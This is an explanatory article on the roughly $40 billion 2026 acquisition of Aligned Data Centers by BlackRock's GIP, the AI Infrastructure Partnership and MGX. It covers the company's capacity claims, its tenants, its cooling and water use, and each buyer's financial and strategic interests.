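# The $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centers

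## What was bought, by whom, and when?

Aligned Data Centers is a Texas company that develops data centres, the buildings that house large numbers of computers, and leases them to technology companies across North and South America. On 21 July 2026, three investors jointly completed their purchase of the company: Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor owned by the US asset manager BlackRock; the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), an investment vehicle that BlackRock, Microsoft and others set up in 2024; and MGX, a technology investment company from Abu Dhabi. They bought 100% of Aligned's equity from funds run by Macquarie Asset Management, part of Australia's Macquarie Group, and from those funds' co-investors. The deal gave Aligned an enterprise value of about $40 billion, according to the joint announcement published that day (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). The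 buyers also committed a further $5 billion to expand Aligned.

Andrew Schaap remains chief executive with the existing management team, and the headquarters stay in Texas. The company says it is based in Dallas, while The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026) places it in Plano, a city on Dallas's northern edge.

The main dates are these:

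- April 2018: A Macquarie fund makes its first investment in Aligned, which then runs two data centres, in Dallas and Phoenix. A second fund adds to the stake in July 2020, according to Macquarie Asset Management (2025).
- 17 September 2024: BlackRock (2024) announces AIP, at first under the name Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership. The plan is to raise $30 billion from investors and to reach $100 billion with borrowing.
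- 15 October 2025: AIP, MGX and GIP agree to buy Aligned. In the joint announcement, Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025), they expect to close in the first half of 2026, subject to regulators' approval.
- 21 July 2026: The sale closes, three weeks after the end of that window. It is AIP's first investment.

### What a data centre does

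A data centre's main job is to supply its servers with uninterrupted power and remove their heat. Transformers and switchgear lower the voltage of grid power and distribute it to the racks, the refrigerator-sized cabinets that hold the servers. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the seconds it takes the generators to start. Nearly all the electricity the servers use turns into heat, so the cooling has to be as dependable as the power. The CRE Finance Council's *Data Center E-Primer* (2026), a guide for property lenders, likens a data centre to a factory for computation and puts the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at 60–70% of development costs. Tenants pay mainly for power, rather than for floor space as they would in a warehouse.

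The industry states the size of a data centre in units of electrical power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?*, a page from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. That averages about 1.2 kilowatts over the 8,760 hours of a year. One megawatt matches the average use of roughly 800 homes, and one gigawatt about 800,000.

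On that scale, Aligned's two sites in 2018, with 85 MW between them, used at most as much power as 70,000 homes. Its present figure of more than 6.4 GW would equal the use of about five million. The 85 MW was in buildings that were already running, but the 6.4 GW is "operational and planned capacity", which also includes sites under construction and sites that are only planned. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore overstate Aligned's growth, at 75-fold. The total can also rise without any new halls opening. In October 2025 it was over 5 GW on 50 campuses, and nine months later it was over 6.4 GW on 51. Neither of the buyers' announcements gives the share that is running.

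### Why AI needs so many

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must be close together to exchange results quickly. Once the model is in use, every answer takes additional computing. Training and use both happen mainly in data centres. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an International Energy Agency overview, traditional data centres use 10 to 25 MW, while the largest class of AI sites can exceed 100 MW.

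Data centres' total electricity use has risen despite better chips and software. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. More people are using AI, and they are using it for more demanding work. Generating video or having an AI agent work through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply. The agency projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or from an average draw of about 55 GW to 108 GW. It also expects that some of the projects now in developers' pipelines will not be built.

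Older buildings help only partly, because AI hardware uses so much power in so little space. The CRE Finance Council estimates that a conventional rack draws 10–15 kilowatts and a rack in an AI cluster over 100. Air cooling has difficulty removing that much heat, and the council estimates that converting an older 10 MW facility to liquid cooling costs $50–100 million. Developers therefore need new sites and a great deal of money. By the council's estimates, technology companies paid for 80% of data-centre development themselves in 2021, and institutional investors were involved in 60% of it by 2025. Asset managers and sovereign wealth funds entered the business as part of this shift.

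### Which layers Aligned supplies

Providing an AI service such as a chatbot involves several businesses, from developing land with a power supply to running the service, and Aligned is in only some of them. In 2025, for example, Aligned announced that Lambda, which rents out AI computing, would lease a new liquid-cooled building then under construction in Plano (*Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure*, 2025).

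| Layer | What it consists of | Who provides it in Plano |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | A site, a grid connection, backup supply | Aligned |
| Building and cooling | Halls, electrical distribution, cooling systems | Aligned |
| Chips | Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and their servers | Lambda, with Nvidia hardware |
| Cloud service | Software through which customers rent computing time | Lambda |
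| AI model | The trained system that people end up using | Lambda's customers |

This division of labour is usual for landlords of Aligned's type. The credit rating agency KBRA describes it at another landlord's data centre in 2026, where one very large cloud company rents about 80 MW of power, space and cooling for its own equipment. That tenant pays a base rent of roughly $65 million a year, plus the operating costs and the electricity bill. So "supplying power" often means that the landlord has secured the grid connection and installed the equipment behind it, while the tenant may still pay for the electricity.

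The $40 billion therefore did not buy a stock of AI chips or any AI model. The buyers use "AI-ready capacity" to mean buildings with enough power and cooling for a tenant's AI chips. Those chips will probably become obsolete long before the building does. The CRE Finance Council puts the lifespan of cooling systems at 15–20 years and of the building shell at 40–50. The tenant pays to replace the chips, but the landlord still needs the tenant to want the space afterwards.

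Data center tenants are often called hyperscalers or neoclouds. A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud computing on a very large scale; *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as examples. Capacity's *What is a neocloud, and why does it matter for digital infrastructure?* (2026) defines a neocloud as a newer kind of cloud company that builds its service around GPUs for AI work, whereas a hyperscaler offers computing for all purposes. Lambda is a neocloud by this definition. Property lenders also use "hyperscale" for a building of 40 MW or more with a single tenant, even if that tenant is not a hyperscaler.

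### Equity, debt and enterprise value

A company like Aligned is financed with debt and equity. Debt is money the company has borrowed and must repay in fixed payments. Equity is money from the owners, who take the first losses and keep whatever is left after lenders are paid. Enterprise value is the value of the whole business, counting both debt and equity.

A house with a mortgage shows the difference between enterprise value and equity value. Suppose the house is worth $500,000, the owner owes the bank $300,000, and the sale includes $10,000 in cash left in a drawer. The enterprise value is $500,000. The equity value is the amount the seller receives, which is $500,000 minus the $300,000 debt plus the $10,000 in cash, or $210,000. The seller receives this amount whether the buyer pays off the mortgage or, if the bank agrees, takes it over. The Corporate Finance Institute's *Enterprise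 Value vs Equity Value* also uses a house as an example, and Wall Street Prep, another training company for bankers, gives the general rule that enterprise value equals equity value plus debt minus cash.

In March 2026, four months before the sale closed, Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced a $2.58 billion credit facility secured on six of its US assets. The facility sets a limit on borrowing, so it does not show how much Aligned owed on 21 July. It does show that Aligned was a borrower, so Macquarie's funds and their co-investors probably received less than $40 billion between them. Neither side's closing announcement gives the amount.

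The extra $5 billion is money the new owners have promised to invest in expanding the business, and is separate from its $40 billion valuation. The Next Web's *The biggest data-centre deal in history just closed, then got $5bn bigger* (2026) adds the two figures and compares the $45 billion total with 6.4 GW, but that total is a poor guide to what the buyers paid.

### Who stands behind "BlackRock-MGX"

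Much of the press left AIP, the first buyer listed in the official announcements, out of its headlines. Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, and The Next Web both led with BlackRock and MGX. Nine months earlier, Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) had described a group led by GIP, with MGX investing alongside.

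The shorthand "BlackRock-MGX" makes some sense because the three buyers are linked. BlackRock owns GIP and is a founder of AIP, and MGX, itself a buyer, is also a founder of AIP. But the shorthand leaves out others whose money is involved. AIP's main financial backers include the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, and Temasek, the Singaporean state investor. BlackRock manages money for clients, and its chief executive, Larry Fink, presented the purchase in October 2025 as an opportunity for them.

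On the day of the closing, Milbank (2026) announced that it had advised Wren House, the Kuwaiti fund's infrastructure arm, on the acquisition. Wren House probably has a substantial interest in the deal, since it hired its own lawyers, but Milbank does not specify whether Wren House invested through AIP or alongside it. The buyers' two announcements leave out how AIP, MGX and GIP divided the ownership.

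## What does Aligned build, and who rents it?

Aligned began by selling energy efficiency as much as server space. The Business Download dates its founding to 2013, and Leaders' *The Pay-for-Use Data Center* reports that its founder, Jakob Carnemark, led it from April of that year. The company was then called Aligned Energy and had four businesses: Inertech made cooling equipment, Energy Metrics tracked power use, Karbon Engineering designed data centres, and Aligned Data Centers rented them out. At the first site, a 30 MW complex in Plano that cost $300 million, customers paid only for the power they used, according to eWeek's *Aligned Energy Opens Industry's First Pay-per-Use Data Center*.

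By mid-2017 the group had a second campus in Phoenix and the backing of a hedge fund, BlueMountain Capital Management. Data Center Knowledge's *Is Aligned Energy Building a Better Mousetrap* (2017) reported that Aligned was still leasing capacity in blocks as small as 300 kilowatts. That year Andrew Schaap joined as chief executive from Digital Realty, a much larger landlord, and shifted the company towards hyperscalers, a change he described to the trade magazine DCD as "a hard left turn". Aligned dropped its software and design businesses, turned Inertech into an internal research department, and stopped offering Inertech's cooling products to competitors.

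Aligned had already changed direction but had built little when a Macquarie fund took a controlling stake in April 2018. Macquarie mainly contributed money for construction. Over eight years it arranged more than $5 billion of new equity from its own funds and co-investors, according to Macquarie Asset Management's *Accelerating the growth of a market-leading data centre platform*.

Aligned entered Latin America by buying ODATA, a data-centre operator that the investment firm Patria had created in 2015. The parties signed the deal in December 2022 and closed it in May 2023, according to Patria's lawyers (Proskauer, 2024). A $1.225 billion loan helped pay for it (Paul Hastings, 2023). At the time, ODATA ran eight data centres: four in Brazil, two in Chile and one each in Colombia and Mexico. Converge Digest's *Aligned Data Centers to acquire ODATA* reports that funds of SDC Capital Partners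 were to take a minority stake in ODATA. The buyers of Aligned may therefore not have acquired all of ODATA.

When the acquisition closed in July 2026, Aligned Data Centers listed its main US markets as Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas, Ohio, Phoenix and Salt Lake City, and its main Latin American markets as São Paulo, Querétaro in Mexico and Santiago in Chile. The company's list of locations also includes Atlanta, Maryland, Hillsboro and the small Texas town of Abernathy. TeleSíntese's *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026) adds Rio de Janeiro and Bogotá.

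### How much of the 6.4 GW is running?

The companies have not disclosed this. After the closing, the trade outlet BTW Media was still waiting for separate figures for operating, under-construction and planned capacity.

The description of the headline number has also changed. The table draws on Macquarie's announcements, Aligned Data Centers (2023) and Pulse 2.0's *Aligned Data Centers Raises Over $12 Billion*.

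| Date | Capacity | How the companies described it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 85 MW | "critical capacity" at two operating sites |
| May 2023 | over 2.5 GW | "critical capacity", "at full buildout" |
| January 2025 | over 5 GW | "planned future capacity" |
| October 2025 | over 5 GW | "operational and planned capacity" |
| July 2026 | over 6.4 GW | "operational and planned capacity" |

Critical capacity is the power available to the servers, excluding power used for cooling. "At full buildout" means once every planned building is complete.

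Other capacity figures have even vaguer labels. Aligned Data Centers' *The Company Behind the World's Best Data Centers* lists 5 GW of "contracted and available capacity", and the company's *Hyperscale Campuses & Build-to-Scale* lists 6.4 GW of "committed power capacity". "Committed" could mean that tenants have signed, that utilities have promised the electricity, or just that Aligned intends to build. Macquarie's case study labels the 6.4 GW "operational and planned" in one place and "planned future capacity" in another. Subtracting one of these totals from another therefore can't give the operating share.

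Aligned still has a lot to build at individual campuses. In Frederick, Maryland, 72 MW was under construction in early 2026 on a campus that could reach 264 MW, according to CommercialSearch's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*. A 540 MW campus near Abernathy, Texas, should open its first building in early 2027 (Converge Digest's *Aligned Data Centers breaks ground on 540 MW Project Caprock in Texas*). Aligned has also broken ground on a 2 GW campus in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Baxtel's directory entry *Aligned* lists that campus as planned for 2029, and in October 2026 its air permit was still awaiting a public hearing. Neither the Texas nor the Pennsylvania campus had a building open when the sale closed. Together they account for about 40% of the 6.4 GW if that figure includes them in full, but Aligned does not specify whether it includes them.

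ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies* estimates that Equinix, one of the largest US operators, had 995 MW active at 91 American data centres in 2025. Aligned would match that with less than a sixth of its 6.4 GW.

A fair growth figure would compare operating capacity in both years. Aligned's capacity has grown about 12-fold since 2018 if 1 GW is running now, or about 24-fold if 2 GW is. Either would be fast growth, but much less than 75-fold.

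Aligned also has not disclosed how much of its whole portfolio is leased. Lenders to some landlords get much more detail. In July 2026, KBRA (2026) described 12 data centres owned by QTS, a competitor of Aligned, as having 493.5 MW of capacity, all leased on initial terms of 15 to 20 years.

Published counts of Aligned's data centres conflict. When the parties announced the sale in October 2025, Macquarie Asset Management reported "50 data centers", Aligned reported 50 campuses, and Profit's *BlackRock, Nvidia-backed group strikes $40 billion AI data center deal* reported "nearly 80 facilities". A campus is a single site that can hold several buildings. For example, the City of Glendale's *Aligned Data Centers Breaks Ground In Glendale* describes one Arizona campus with four planned data centres, the first of them 72 MW. Macquarie was evidently counting campuses. Fierce Network's *What you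 need to know about the $40B Aligned Data Centers deal* uses "50 facilities" and "50 campuses" for the same portfolio.

The figure of nearly 80 probably comes from Aligned's website, which listed 78 facilities in September 2025. The number has since risen to 87, which the company describes on its homepage as data centres "under management & future development". The count therefore includes buildings that do not exist yet, so Profit's figure of about 80 data centres that Aligned "operates" is almost certainly too high.

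### Renting by the megawatt

Hyperscale tenants often sign a lease before the data center is built. The landlord finds land and a source of power. The tenant reserves a number of megawatts for ten years or more, and the landlord builds halls to suit the tenant's equipment. Once the landlord hands over the reserved capacity, the tenant owes rent on all of it, even if half the racks are empty. The tenant usually pays separately for the electricity it uses.

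The CRE Finance Council puts typical hyperscale rents in the main US markets at $100–150 per kilowatt a month for 10- to 15-year leases signed in 2025. At those rates, a 72 MW building like the one in Glendale would bring in $86–130 million a year. Aligned does not publish its rents, but a competitor's deal fits the range. Applied Digital signed a 15-year lease for 300 MW worth $7.5 billion, according to The Star's *Applied Digital signs $7.5 billion AI data center lease with US hyperscaler* (2026), which comes to about $139 per kilowatt a month. The 80 MW data centre that KBRA rated brings in $65 million a year, or only about $68 per kilowatt a month, perhaps because the lease is older.

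Most hyperscale leases are net leases, in which the tenant pays some or all of the operating costs on top of the rent. In the strictest version, the tenant also operates the site and replaces worn-out equipment. KBRA considers this good for the landlord's near-term cash flow but possibly bad for the building's value when the lease ends. It also warns that tenants have been winning broader rights to leave early or give back space, which makes a long lease less certain than its stated term suggests.

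This is nearly the reverse of what Aligned first sold. Under its early "utilization curve pricing", a customer could reserve 1 MW, start with half, and later grow into the rest or release it. Data Center Knowledge doubted in 2017 that large companies would want this, since many preferred a fixed bill. The pricing also left Aligned paying for idle equipment, which is tolerable in a 30 MW building but would be much harder to sustain across a campus of several hundred megawatts.

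Aligned now sells space in "gigascale" campuses, "build-to-scale" data centres and multi-tenant buildings (Aligned Data Centers). It competes partly on speed. Schaap told DCD that Aligned built two halls with 12 MW in Ashburn, Virginia, in under six months, and that it could start a customer with 2 to 20 MW and expand beyond that in as little as 12 weeks. These are the company's best cases from before the AI boom.

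### Who the tenants are

The fullest public statement about Aligned's customers comes from Ahmed Yahia, the chief executive of MGX, one of the buyers. He said in October 2025 that "all hyperscalers are their customers" and that hyperscalers make up more than 80% of Aligned's business (Essaid, *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*). Yahia was promoting the purchase that day, and he did not name the hyperscalers or say whether the 80% referred to revenue or megawatts.

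The Bank for International Settlements gives five companies as examples of hyperscalers: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Only Oracle has a documented tie to Aligned, whose homepage carries endorsements from two managers in Oracle's cloud business. The only evidence that the other four rent from Aligned is Yahia's word. The claim is plausible, since data-centre landlords often sign confidentiality agreements, which could explain the lack of other evidence. Aligned's managers were already citing such agreements in 2017, when the only new tenant they could name was DHISCO, a company that handled hotel and airline reservations.

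The other documented customers are smaller. SiliconANGLE (2025) names Nutanix, a software company, and Datto, an IT services provider. Lambda, the neocloud, is due to occupy all of the Plano building that Aligned calls DFW-04. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists that building at 425,500 square feet, with its inspection complete. The building is therefore probably finished, but the listing doesn't show that Lambda's chips are running there.

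A bond sale a week after the closing gives some support to Yahia's account. Aligned Data Centers (2026) raised $1.18 billion against the rents from four campuses in three markets. The campuses have 14 customers, and large companies with investment-grade credit ratings (a low risk of default) pay over 90% of the rent, which fits a business dominated by hyperscalers. The rent share does not confirm the 80%, because banks and insurers can also have investment-grade ratings, and Aligned had reason to choose campuses with dependable tenants when borrowing against only four of its 51. Nobody has disclosed how the 80% divides among the hyperscalers, so it is unclear how exposed Aligned would be if one large tenant left.

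### How the cooling works

In Aligned's air-cooled halls, fans push air through the servers, where it picks up heat from the chips. A wall of large, slow fans then draws the hot air across coils filled with coolant, and the cooled air returns to the racks. The coolant carries the heat to outdoor equipment, which releases it into the open air. The coolant then flows back to the coils. No outside air enters the halls. Aligned calls the fan-and-coil units Delta Cubes and adds more as a customer installs denser equipment.

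Aligned Data Centers puts the limit of this method at about 50 kilowatts per rack, half the power of many AI racks. The method is limited because air holds very little heat. The heat a coolant removes each second equals its flow times the heat each unit of volume absorbs per degree times the number of degrees it warms. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, and a cubic metre of water about 4,200. If the coolant warms by 15°C, a 100-kilowatt rack needs about 5.6 cubic metres of air every second, or 1.6 litres of water. To pass through the front of a standard rack at that rate, the air would have to move at about 17 kilometres an hour.

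Aligned introduced its liquid cooling system, DeltaFlow, in 2024. It circulates a mixture of water and glycol, an antifreeze. In the usual design for AI servers, the liquid passes through metal plates pressed against the chips, so the heat barely enters the air. The heat then travels outdoors much as it does in the air-cooled halls. Aligned Data Centers' *Protecting Regional Water Resources* (2025) advertises that liquid removes heat "up to 1,000x more efficiently than air", but does not state what is being measured. Any competitor's liquid system has the same advantage over air.

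Hybrid cooling uses both methods in one hall. Liquid removes heat from the processors, and air removes it from memory, power supplies and other parts that have no plates. With liquid and hybrid cooling, Aligned offers 350 kilowatts or more per rack. It also says tenants can move from air to liquid without a complete refit. If that holds in practice, it could save a lot of money, because the CRE Finance Council estimates that converting an older 10 MW facility costs $50–100 million. Aligned has not published the cost of converting one of its own buildings.

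### Water against electricity

Liquid cooling doesn't have to use up any water. The liquid inside the building recirculates, so water use depends on how the outdoor equipment gets rid of the heat. There are two main ways to do this.

A data center can shed heat by evaporating water or by blowing outdoor air across dry coils. Evaporation uses about 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat removed, and that water leaves the site as vapour. Dry coils consume almost no water, but they cannot cool the liquid inside them below the outdoor temperature. On a hot afternoon in Phoenix, the fans have to work harder, and compressors like those in a refrigerator may have to provide the rest of the cooling.

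The industry measures electricity and water use separately. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, fans and other overheads use 0.2 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing. Using water on site can often lower a data centre's PUE, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of the 20 largest operators.

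Aligned's rules for its "green" bonds indicate how much extra power water-free cooling may use. To qualify, a data centre with water-based cooling needs a PUE of 1.35 or below, while one with water-free cooling may go up to 1.45. In a fully loaded 72 MW building, that difference of 0.1 is 7.2 MW of extra power around the clock, about as much as 5,800 American homes use. Equinix's *Natural Resources* reports a WUE of 1.55 in 2024 for its data centres with evaporative cooling and 0.95 for all its sites. At 1.55, the same 72 MW building would use about 980 million litres (260 million gallons) of water a year. Aligned's claim to save "10s of millions of gallons" per data centre each year therefore looks believable and perhaps modest, provided its buildings are in fact cooled without water.

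Aligned describes its present design as waterless apart from kitchens and toilets, but its older data centres may use water for cooling. Its early system was "adiabatic", a term for cooling that evaporates some water, and its literature at the time promised up to 85% less water use than traditional systems. The research firm Sustainalytics, which reviews the green bonds, also describes several sites as water-based. Its *Aligned Energy Holdings, LP* (2023) uses the term for data centres in Phoenix, Ashburn, Salt Lake City and Dallas, and its *Aligned Energy Holdings, LP* (2024) uses it for ones in Salt Lake City, Ashburn and Northlake, near Chicago.

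The label may be wrong in places. Sustainalytics found that every project complied, yet it gives the Northlake site a PUE of 1.45, which would meet the limit for water-free cooling but not the one for water-based cooling. It relied on documents that Aligned supplied and made no site visits.

The claims about electricity have a similar weakness, because they rest on guarantees and design values rather than meter readings. In 2017 Aligned offered leases with a guaranteed PUE of 1.15, even in Dallas and Phoenix. The Sustainalytics reviews give 1.35 to 1.45, which is at least twice the overhead. The two sets of numbers may be compatible, since the reviews use design PUE, which engineers calculate in advance, often with a margin for difficult conditions. The estimated savings in the 2024 review, about 125,000 megawatt-hours a year, are also based on design values.

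Aligned mostly compares its sites' water use with that of the previous occupants. It projects that its site in Perkins Township, Ohio, will use 99% less water than the previous industrial user, and that its Glendale site will use over 73% less than the rose farm that was once there. Roses need a lot of water, so the Glendale site could still use a substantial amount. Measured averages across all of Aligned's running data centres would be a better test. Of the 20 largest operators, 13 publish such averages for both power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE).

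## Who are the buyers, and what does each stand to gain?

AIP, MGX and GIP are the only direct buyers of Aligned, but about a dozen organisations are connected to the purchase. Some invested in AIP and so own part of Aligned indirectly. Others advise AIP or supply equipment. A few may also rent space from Aligned, which would give them a reason to want low rents.

| Participant | Connection to Aligned | What it could gain |
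|---|---|---|
| BlackRock and its subsidiary GIP | GIP is a direct buyer; both founded AIP | Fees, and returns for clients |
| MGX | Direct buyer and AIP founder | Returns, and a larger role in AI for Abu Dhabi |
| Kuwait Investment Authority, Temasek | Anchor investors in AIP | Long-term returns |
| Microsoft | AIP founder, probably a tenant | Space that other investors pay to build |
| Nvidia | AIP member and technical adviser | Chip sales to tenants |
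| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | AIP member, possible tenant | Space for its computers |
| Cisco (networks), GE Vernova (turbines and grid equipment), NextEra Energy (electricity) | AIP's technology and energy partners | Orders |

The connections come mainly from the announcement that Aligned Data Centers published in October 2025. The gains are partly inferred from each company's business.

### How AIP raises and spends money

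AIP uses equity from large investors and borrowed money to buy or build data centres and the energy projects that supply them. If it reaches its targets of $30 billion in equity and $100 billion in total, lenders will supply $70 billion, or $2.33 for every dollar of equity.

Borrowing on that scale magnifies good and bad results. Suppose AIP buys $100 of data centres with $30 of equity and $70 of debt at 6% interest, which costs $4.20 a year. If the buildings earn $8 a year after running costs, the investors keep $3.80, a return of 12.7% on their $30. If the buildings earn only $5, the investors keep 80 cents, a return of 2.7%.

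AIP started with four members: BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX. On 19 March 2025 they announced that Nvidia and xAI would join, according to BlackRock (2025). GE Vernova and NextEra agreed on the same day to help with energy supply.

AIP held its initial closing in October 2025, the same month it agreed to buy Aligned, according to Ropes & Gray, the law firm that advised Temasek. At an initial closing, a fund accepts its first investors and can start buying while it keeps raising money. In January 2026 Fink told analysts that AIP had raised over $12.5 billion "from partnership founders and clients" (BlackRock's *BLK Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). That was about 42% of the equity target. Fink did not say how much came from each group.

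The January figure appears to be the latest public total. PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal* and similar reports are all based on that one call. In August 2026 BlackRock (2026) still described the $30 billion as an aim. In October Fink gave a figure of $68 billion raised in 12 months, but that covers all of BlackRock's private-markets business, so it is weak evidence of how much AIP has raised.

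24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *BlackRock's $68 billion private markets raise signals a fee model shift*, quotes Fink as saying in the same remarks that AIP had "made its first deployment this quarter", which matches the timing of the Aligned closing in July. Investors in private funds usually commit a sum and pay it in only when the manager finds something to buy, so much of the $12.5 billion had probably not been paid in by January. Even the whole amount would cover less than a third of Aligned's $40 billion enterprise value, so AIP could not have bought the company alone without heavy borrowing.

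### BlackRock and GIP: fees on a larger scale

BlackRock mostly invests other people's money, so it gains mainly from fees. Managers of private funds typically charge a yearly percentage of the money they manage and take a share of any profits. InvestmentNews' *BlackRock rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets* notes that private assets generally carry higher fee margins than exchange-traded funds, the low-cost products BlackRock is best known for.

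At the start of 2026, BlackRock's annual base fees were approaching $21 billion on about $14 trillion of client assets, or roughly 0.15%. AIP's fees are not public, but if they were 1% a year, $12.5 billion would bring in $125 million, as much as BlackRock earns on about $83 billion of client assets at its average rate.

AIP also fits BlackRock's wider plans. The company wants to raise $400 billion for private markets between 2025 and 2030, and to earn over 30% of its revenue from private markets and technology by 2030. Its chief financial officer, Martin Small, told analysts in July 2026 that GIP's profit margin on recurring fees was above 50% when it joined the group (BlackRock (2026)). BlackRock's overall operating margin that quarter was 45.9%. According to Fink, BlackRock did not include AIP when it valued GIP, so any fees from AIP are extra.

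The clients take most of the investment risk. They profit if Aligned's rents and value grow, and BlackRock may share in that profit. If Aligned does badly, they lose money, while BlackRock may still collect its yearly fee. Fink has described infrastructure as a source of steady cash and protection against inflation, attractive to people saving for retirement. Aligned's leased buildings fit that description fairly well, but its unbuilt campuses do not, because they need years of spending before they produce any rent.

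BlackRock can also earn fees from lending. Fink said in July 2026 that GIP and HPS, the group's private credit business, were working together on very large infrastructure financings, and that these need even more debt than equity. BlackRock may therefore manage money for both the owners of a data centre and its lenders. Their interests conflict if the borrower runs short of cash, because the lenders want repayment while the owners want more time to pay. It is unclear whether HPS has lent to Aligned.

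BlackRock also has interests in data centres outside Aligned. It owns 80% of a project to build one for Meta in El Paso, Texas, and was raising $12 billion of debt for it on the day after the Aligned closing (Stanciuc, *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*, 2026). GIP also has a €2 billion joint venture with ACS, a Spanish construction group, with a projected 1.7 GW across the US, Europe, Asia and Australia (w.media, *BlackRock and Microsoft's tech consortium raises US$12.5 billion for AI infrastructure development*, 2026). BlackRock would earn something whether a hyperscaler looking for space chose Aligned or one of these projects.

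### MGX: returns and national strategy

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chairs MGX. Its backers are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In July 2026, the month the sale closed, MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund, according to The Next Web. How much of that money, if any, went into Aligned is not public.

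Abu Dhabi is trying to own a part of every layer of the AI business, at home and abroad. MGX's remit runs from semiconductors to software. In an interview with Essaid in October 2025, its chief executive, Ahmed Yahia, listed Aligned among five "platforms" for AI infrastructure. The others were Vantage, another data-centre developer; Khazna, which belongs to G42; a planned 5 GW AI campus in the United Arab Emirates; and a partnership vehicle that can invest in any of them or in new assets. The campus is to include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW computing cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank.

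Aligned adds a large American landlord to that collection. Yahia compared digital infrastructure to logistics, without which a country cannot have manufacturing. On that view, the purchase could be worthwhile for Abu Dhabi even at a modest financial return, if it brings closer ties to American technology companies. Yahia did not claim this, and presented the deal as an investment in a company "built for efficiency and growth". The state connection also raised national security questions for regulators.

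MGX has a conflict similar to BlackRock's, because Vantage and Aligned both build for hyperscalers in the US. Yahia said that only four or five companies in the world could build gigawatt-scale sites. If so, an investor in two of them has less to gain from a price war between them, which gives tenants more reason to worry about the overlapping stakes.

### Kuwait and Temasek: money without a computing business

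The Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek have the simplest motives because neither sells AI chips or runs a large cloud service. They gain if Aligned charges good rents to reliable tenants and later rises in value. Both are "anchor investors", meaning they committed large sums early, which helped AIP attract others. In return, anchor investors often get lower fees or the right to put extra money directly into a purchase. The amounts they committed and their terms with AIP are private.

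Temasek invested in AIP, according to Ropes & Gray, so it owns part of Aligned through the partnership. Wren House, the Kuwaiti infrastructure investor that Milbank advised, may have invested alongside AIP as well as through it, which would be common for a fund of Kuwait's size. If so, either Aligned has an investor beyond the three buyers in the official announcements, or one of the three is holding a stake on Wren House's behalf.

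### Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI: partners with products to sell or computers to house

Kuwait and Temasek want data centres to be profitable, while xAI needs somewhere to train and run its AI models and may simply want data centres to exist and be cheap. Fortune's *BlackRock's $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush* (2025) groups all three as "additional participants" in AIP, which is reasonable as a list of who joined after the start but doesn't show this difference.

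Microsoft has a similar interest on a larger scale. Data centres tie up a lot of money for years before they earn any, but when a landlord builds them, Microsoft can spread the cost over the lease and keep its cash for chips. Its membership of AIP helps bring other investors' money into the kind of building it rents. Meta's El Paso project serves the same purpose, since BlackRock's 80% ownership keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet.

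Nvidia gains when anyone fills a data centre with its chips, even if it has no contract with Aligned, as Lambda's lease in Plano shows. Nvidia has also encouraged investors outside AIP. In August 2026, BlackRock and five other financial firms announced plans to mobilise over $500 billion through platforms that finance Nvidia computing (Lindholm, 2026, *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn*). That is five times AIP's most ambitious target, so Nvidia hardly depends on Aligned.

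The partners have changed how they describe Nvidia's place in AIP. In March 2025 they announced that Nvidia and xAI "will join" and that Nvidia would continue as a technical adviser. By October they were listing Nvidia among the companies that founded AIP in September 2024, while still describing xAI as an addition, although the two had joined on the same day. This is most likely because Nvidia had been advising the group before it became a member. Nvidia may also have invested more than xAI, but the partners have not published either company's investment, so it is hard to infer from the word "founder" how much of Aligned Nvidia owns.

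### Who controls Aligned?

The three buyers have not disclosed how they split ownership of Aligned, who sits on its board, how many votes each buyer has, or which decisions need everyone's consent. One buyer may hold a majority, or there may be no single controlling owner.

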